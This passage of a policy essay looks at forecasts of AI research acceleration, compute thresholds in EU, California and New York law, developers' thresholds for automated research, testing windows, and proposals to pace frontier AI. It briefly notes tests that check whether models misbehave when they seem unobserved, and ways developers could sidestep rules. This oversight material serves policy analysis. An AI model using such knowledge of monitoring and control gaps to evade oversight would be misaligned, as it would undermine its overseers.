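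The AI Futures Model, a public forecasting tool from the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also assumes that progress is continuous. It starts from METR's time horizons. Users choose how fast horizons are doubling now and whether later doublings will be easier or harder. The model then estimates when AI will automate coding and, later, all AI research, with progress speeding up as AI does more of the work. One of its developers used a median of 5.5 months for the current doubling time, slower than the recent trend, partly because that trend might be temporary.

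The analyst who wrote about Mythos Preview also tried this model. With a one-month doubling time, it predicted that AI would be able to automate all AI research by about February 2027, and with a two-month doubling time, by August 2027. A user who takes the doubling time from a period that contains a one-time jump is therefore assuming that the jump will keep recurring. Both kinds of model also need a forecast of training compute, which may grow more slowly once developers can no longer lengthen training runs.

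Gaps between releases matter most when AI systems speed up their own development. A smooth model assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. Progress is slower if the AI systems doing the research improve only with each release. Suppose software initially doubles once a month, and the pace of research doubles after every five doublings of software. After six months, the smooth model gives 12.9 doublings, compared with 9.8 if the AI researchers improve with monthly releases and 7.5 if they improve with quarterly ones. The quarterly releases also grow, from 3 doublings in the first to 4.5 in the second. A forecaster who uses the smooth model would expect progress too early and underestimate the size of the later jumps. The error would be smaller if tools and post-training updates improved the AI researchers between releases.

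### Telling a jump from a lasting acceleration

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on whether a jump in scores is a one-time gain or the start of a lasting increase in pace. If a capability is 42 index points away and scores rise by 14 points a year, it should arrive in three years. A one-time jump of 5.8 points, like the one at Mythos Preview, would bring it forward by five months, while a lasting doubling of the pace would bring it forward by 18 months.

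A forecaster can look for both effects at once. If b is the old slope and a model comes out t years after the break, its score should be above the old trend by

J + c × b × t

where J is the size of the jump and c is the lasting change in pace, so c is 1 if the pace doubled. Mythos Preview was the only model at the break, where t is zero, so it could show only J. A second model gives an estimate of c but leaves nothing to check it against. Only a third and later models can show whether the equation fits.

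The models used in a forecast have to be separate pieces of evidence. METR's graph of Anthropic's scores includes unreleased models, and dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay took each pair to be two versions of the same pre-trained model. If so, counting both as independent evidence makes the trend look more certain than it is. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the graph fairly well, but a jump alone does not. That is a smaller acceleration than METR's 1.9. The fit is also informal, dprkay expected both effects, and there are too few data points to rule out other combinations.

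Comparing models of the same size is a good way to separate the effect of scale from the pace of research. If a developer moves to a larger size once and its research pace stays the same, later models of that size should improve at the same rate as models did before the move. The Mythos models did roughly that in Anthropic's published scores up to September. However, product names are an imperfect guide to size, and distillation can transfer a larger model's gains to a smaller one.

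This test would be much stronger with figures for training compute. A forecaster could then estimate how much each model should have gained from extra compute, subtract that, and see whether the remaining gains had sped up. Developers rarely publish these figures, but METR saw Anthropic's and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the past year's acceleration. Larger runs don't always produce visible jumps, though. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) described progress after several runs much bigger than GPT-4's as somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps.

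If AI systems are causing the acceleration, their help to researchers should also grow from one model to the next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much help would be needed to double the pace of progress, using a formula like Greenblatt's but weighting labor and compute equally. Algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires speeding up labor 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

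A controlled experiment gives a smaller number, although it measured something different. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Multiplying that by the twofold gain that the median Anthropic researcher had reported from Opus 4.6 gives 3.6-fold, well short of 10. The gain could be larger now because Anthropic has since used stronger models, but it could be smaller across all research because the task was well suited to AI. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the help is growing fast enough to keep the pace doubled.

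Some forecasts assume that the pace of progress will keep rising. Cotra calculated that a simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the METR assessment as suggesting that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. Both presented these as naive extrapolations. A one-year average that includes a jump in the middle can't show whether the pace was rising.

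Forecasters can also check how often their method has raised false alarms by refitting the trend at each past release with only the data available then, as Anthropic did with its index. On METR's chart, Opus 4.6 would have raised an alarm. Its horizon was 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 73 days earlier, which implies a doubling every 1.9 months. By November, with more models and better tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. The test has to use the scores as METR first published them, because later corrections would hide some of the errors forecasters faced at the time.

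Failing to detect a speed-up can be just as misleading as detecting a false one. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a change reliably.

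## Oversight when progress comes in jumps

Governments and AI developers need to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. Laws mostly use training compute to do this, which a developer knows before a run begins. Developers base their policies on what a model can do, including how much it speeds up AI research. As algorithms improve, compute becomes a worse guide to capability, and a large jump can leave too little time to test what a new model can do.

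### Which compute the laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies above 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report on new models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold as California and, since lawmakers amended it in 2026, follows California's definitions closely.

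| Law | Threshold | Compute that the text names |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pre-training, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Largely as in California |

None of these definitions mentions experiments. Final training runs use only a small share of research compute, so most of it is not counted. Including the compute used for experiments would be awkward, because one experiment may help several models or none.

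Whether a law applies to a model can depend on whether it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer pre-trains a small model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly on 5 trillion tokens generated by a larger model with 400 billion active parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the data took another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European definition counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, don't specify whether the compute used to train the larger model also counts.

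The main advantage of a compute threshold is early warning. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so regulators can hear about a large run before it finishes, which is earlier than any capability test could alert them.

### What a tenfold efficiency gain does to a threshold

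Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above all three thresholds. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, another developer can match the model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model is above the European threshold but below the American ones. After a second tenfold gain, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, and none of the thresholds applies. At the prices Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese companies, the two gains together cut the cost of the run from about $440 million to $4.4 million.

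A hundredfold gain in efficiency takes two years if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and a little over four if it improves threefold. Smaller runs could take longer to see that gain than the average rate suggests, because scale-dependent improvements help them less.

Something similar may already have happened with reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimated that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guessed that o1 took ten times as much. If the guess is right, only o1 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

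Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the law. The best models will probably stay above the thresholds, because leading developers use efficiency gains to train better models instead of cheaper ones. A fixed threshold therefore still covers new capabilities when they first appear, and by the time a small developer can reproduce them, others have had a year or more to study them. This delay helps somewhat with cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to fix their software, but it helps less with biological weapons, because assistance in making one stays dangerous however many people have studied it.

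The EU's AI Act partly allows for progress in algorithms. The Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve. In California, a state agency reviews the definitions every year, but only lawmakers can change them.

AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would lower California's threshold to 10²⁵, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The tenfold cut would offset one year of efficiency gains at the faster rate, or about two years at the slower one, so lawmakers would soon have to cut the threshold again. Each cut would also cover more developers, including some whose models are well behind the best.

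### Developers' thresholds for automated research

Developers once used effective compute to decide when to test their models. In their first safety policies, from 2023 and 2024, OpenAI planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase.

A testing trigger based on effective compute is reached more often when progress is faster. If training compute grows 4.8-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, effective compute rises fourfold about every four months. If efficiency grows only threefold a year, the same rise takes about six months. But a developer has to know how fast its algorithms are improving, and if it underestimates the gain, it will test too late.

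Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, now relies on thresholds for particular dangers. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold for automated research covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. For AI research, Anthropic interprets this as compressing two years of progress into one.

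Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold, because the danger the policy describes is that AI systems could take over research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Neither a discovery by human researchers nor a larger training run shows that AI can do this. If every speed-up counted, a developer could cross the threshold just by buying more chips.

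The weakness of this approach is that faster progress leaves testers less time, whatever its cause. If a human discovery doubles the pace of progress, safety staff have half as long to prepare for a given level of capability. A developer could address this by setting two thresholds, one for AI's contribution to research and another for the overall pace.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines a "high" level as a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, measured against a 2024 baseline. The "critical" level is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one threshold for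 AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress above historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

The fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's higher threshold is much easier to recognize than a doubling, but by the time it appears, a developer might have only weeks between model generations. OpenAI's lower threshold is meant to give earlier warning.

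The baseline also matters. If a developer's pace of progress rises by 40% a year, it almost doubles in two years. A developer that compares each year only with the one before could miss that change, so OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2024 is safer.

### Proving the cause to outsiders

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's account of what caused an acceleration. Readers of the Mythos Preview system card, for example, had to take Anthropic's explanation of the jump largely on trust.

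METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey in the report had too few participants, overly coarse questions, and problematic framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

A threshold of exactly two also causes problems when the estimate is close to it. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a confidential version. The central estimate there was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR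 calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic avoided part of this difficulty in November by looking ahead. On November 9 it said that it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag, but forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and a developer that wanted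 to delay stricter precautions could forecast that the threshold was further off.

Letting evaluators into the company is the most direct remedy, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best example so far. METR learned much more than it could have from published scores. It could not share most of this because it had agreed to let Anthropic remove any nonpublic information from the published assessment, though METR could say when information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR also worked at Anthropic's invitation. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not depend on the company's goodwill for access.

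### How much time there is to test

A long training run gives people more chances to notice a problem and stop training. Developers can test saved copies of the model, study how it works internally, and set traps to see whether it misbehaves when it seems to be unobserved. Inspectors who visit the data center every 90 days will always catch a 90-day run in progress, but if better algorithms make 29 days the best length for a run, they will catch only about a third of runs.

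A training run that uses the same compute in less time needs more chips, which makes it easier to detect in one respect. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days or 96,000 for 30 days. Inspectors who monitor large clusters and their power use could still notice the shorter run, but they would have to act sooner.

Tests that involve people are the hardest to schedule. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several snapshots of the model. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe for dangerous abilities, took longer, as did trials of how much the model helps people, so Anthropic ran both on an earlier snapshot. It then used the automated tests to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. This works if the model changes little between the snapshot and the final version. To finish within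 a 29-day training run, a four-week trial would have to begin before the model had learned much.

A developer can always test a model after training and release it later. The length of a run limits testing only if the developer is unwilling to wait, and competition puts developers who wait at a disadvantage.

A large jump can make a new model harder to evaluate even when there is plenty of time, because existing tests may be too easy for it. Suppose the current model scores 50% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, where going from 20% to 80% takes 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a pace of 14 index points a year, a new model two months later should score about 63%. If it also jumps six index points above the trend, it should score about 86%, and the test will soon stop distinguishing between strong models. Because of this problem, Anthropic had to rely more on score trends, which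 are noisy, and staff reports, which are subjective, when evaluating Mythos Preview.

Smaller, more frequent releases help with oversight. If a capability becomes dangerous at some unknown point on the index, the first model past that point will overshoot it by half the gain between releases on average. That is a little over one point with a release every two months, and seven points with a release every year. People also learn from each model how the next is likely to behave.

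On the other hand, frequent releases use up testing capacity. At their average intervals since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would together release 13 or 14 leading models a year. A government team that needs a month for each model could not keep up with even those three companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of a proposed framework that would require developers to submit new models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little effect if CAISI did not have enough staff.

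### Use inside the company

A new model can affect AI research before customers see it. Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before most of its staff could use Mythos Preview, mainly to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. A day is long enough to look for obvious misbehavior but much too short for trials with people.

Laws that focus on public release poorly cover the period when a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a developer could start using a model, improve its research with the model for six weeks, and release it, all between two summaries.

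Testing before internal use would close this gap, but staff often find problems that formal tests miss, and they need access to the model to do so. A developer could begin with a small group that uses the model only to test it, and allow wider use later.

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at improving future models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Dario Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

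At the current pace, waiting 14 days to use each new model would make little difference. In METR's pilot experiment, researchers worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. If models keep improving at that rate, and overall progress grows as productivity to the power 0.4, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, always using models that are 14 days older would slow progress by about 3%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 11 to 16%. These figures may be too high, because the task in the experiment suited AI well.

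The wait would matter more if AI systems were improving themselves very quickly. If each model has to exist for 14 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, however fast the research goes. A 75-day wait would allow fewer than five. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and slows it most when it is fastest, which is a good property for a safety measure. But it is hard to enforce. An outsider would have to know when training ended and what staff used the model for, and a developer could avoid the wait by presenting one continuing run as several updates, each too small to advance the frontier.

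### Proposals to limit the pace

According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country build AI above a given level of capability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing a speed and adjusting it as security and institutions improve, whereas a pause would stop progress and might resume it later from a worse position. Leicht also warns that wanting to pace the frontier is much easier than defending any particular way to do it.

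In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He opposed a complete pause because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security and safety work.

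Delaying a training run does not stop the research that feeds into it. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, six more weeks of research would make the delayed run's methods about 1.3 times as efficient. The model would arrive later but be somewhat better than it would have been, and this bigger jump in capability would offset part of the delay. Anthropic's decision to move staff away from capability research should reduce this effect. A law that only postponed training runs would let developers keep improving their methods and use those improvements once it expired.

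The SAFE AI Act would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum standard that states could build on. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a later discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

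A limit on capabilities targets what people worry about, and developers couldn't escape it by finding better algorithms. But enforcing it requires a precise measure. At 14 index points a year, scores should rise 3.5 points in a quarter, but the 95% interval for one of Anthropic's recent scores spans about ten points on Anthropic's version of the index. Updates to the data can also shift a score, as happened with Mythos 5. A developer near the limit could dispute almost any ruling, or avoid training on the tasks in the index while improving at others.

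An annual limit of 14 points would let a developer save its improvements for a year and release them all at once, so the regulator would also need to limit the size of each step. It would have to apply both limits to internal models.

Inputs such as training compute are easier to count, but a fixed limit on them becomes looser every year as algorithms get more efficient. If efficiency rises tenfold a year and the government wants effective compute to grow only threefold, training compute has to fall by 70% each year. Setting the limit would therefore require a good estimate of algorithmic progress, which researchers don't yet have.

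California's SB 27, introduced alongside AB 1, would limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research. According to Mowshowitz, it would also set minimum spending on safety and security, require a delay before new models help with AI research, and allow limits on the speed and level of capabilities. Mowshowitz supported the bill but said that a year earlier, the risk of poor implementation would have seemed too great. One supporter of AB 1, who posts as Roon, was particularly worried about the compute caps.

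That worry is reasonable, because research can still grow under a proportional cap if a company's total compute is growing. OpenAI's research spending rose in 2025, for example, although research took a smaller share of its compute. The effect would also depend on whether final training runs count as research. If they don't, a company could move compute from experiments into a much larger run. In the simple model of that choice, if each doubling of research compute doubles efficiency, raising the final run's share from 10% to 50% almost triples effective compute. The cap would slow later research but could make the next jump bigger.

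A rule that covers both experiments and final runs would avoid this, and a cap on the total amount of compute would be stronger than a cap on the proportion. Either cap would require companies to report how they use their chips. Those reports would be valuable even without a cap, because regulators could learn of large runs in advance and check claims about what caused an acceleration.

Critics of a national limit point out that developers in other countries would continue. Lifland and colleagues replied that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to distill and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind. But distillation mostly helps them catch up, so they could still narrow the gap with a leader that had slowed down, and their own research would eventually put them ahead.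 A national limit therefore depends more on international agreement the longer it lasts.

Two other bills in Congress would not limit the growth of capabilities. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and its timing its biggest problem. Under that act, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model by emergency order almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. At their recent pace, Anthropic or OpenAI would release about eight more leading models in that time. If efficiency keeps improving tenfold a year, training a model of a given capability would then take about a thirtieth as much compute.
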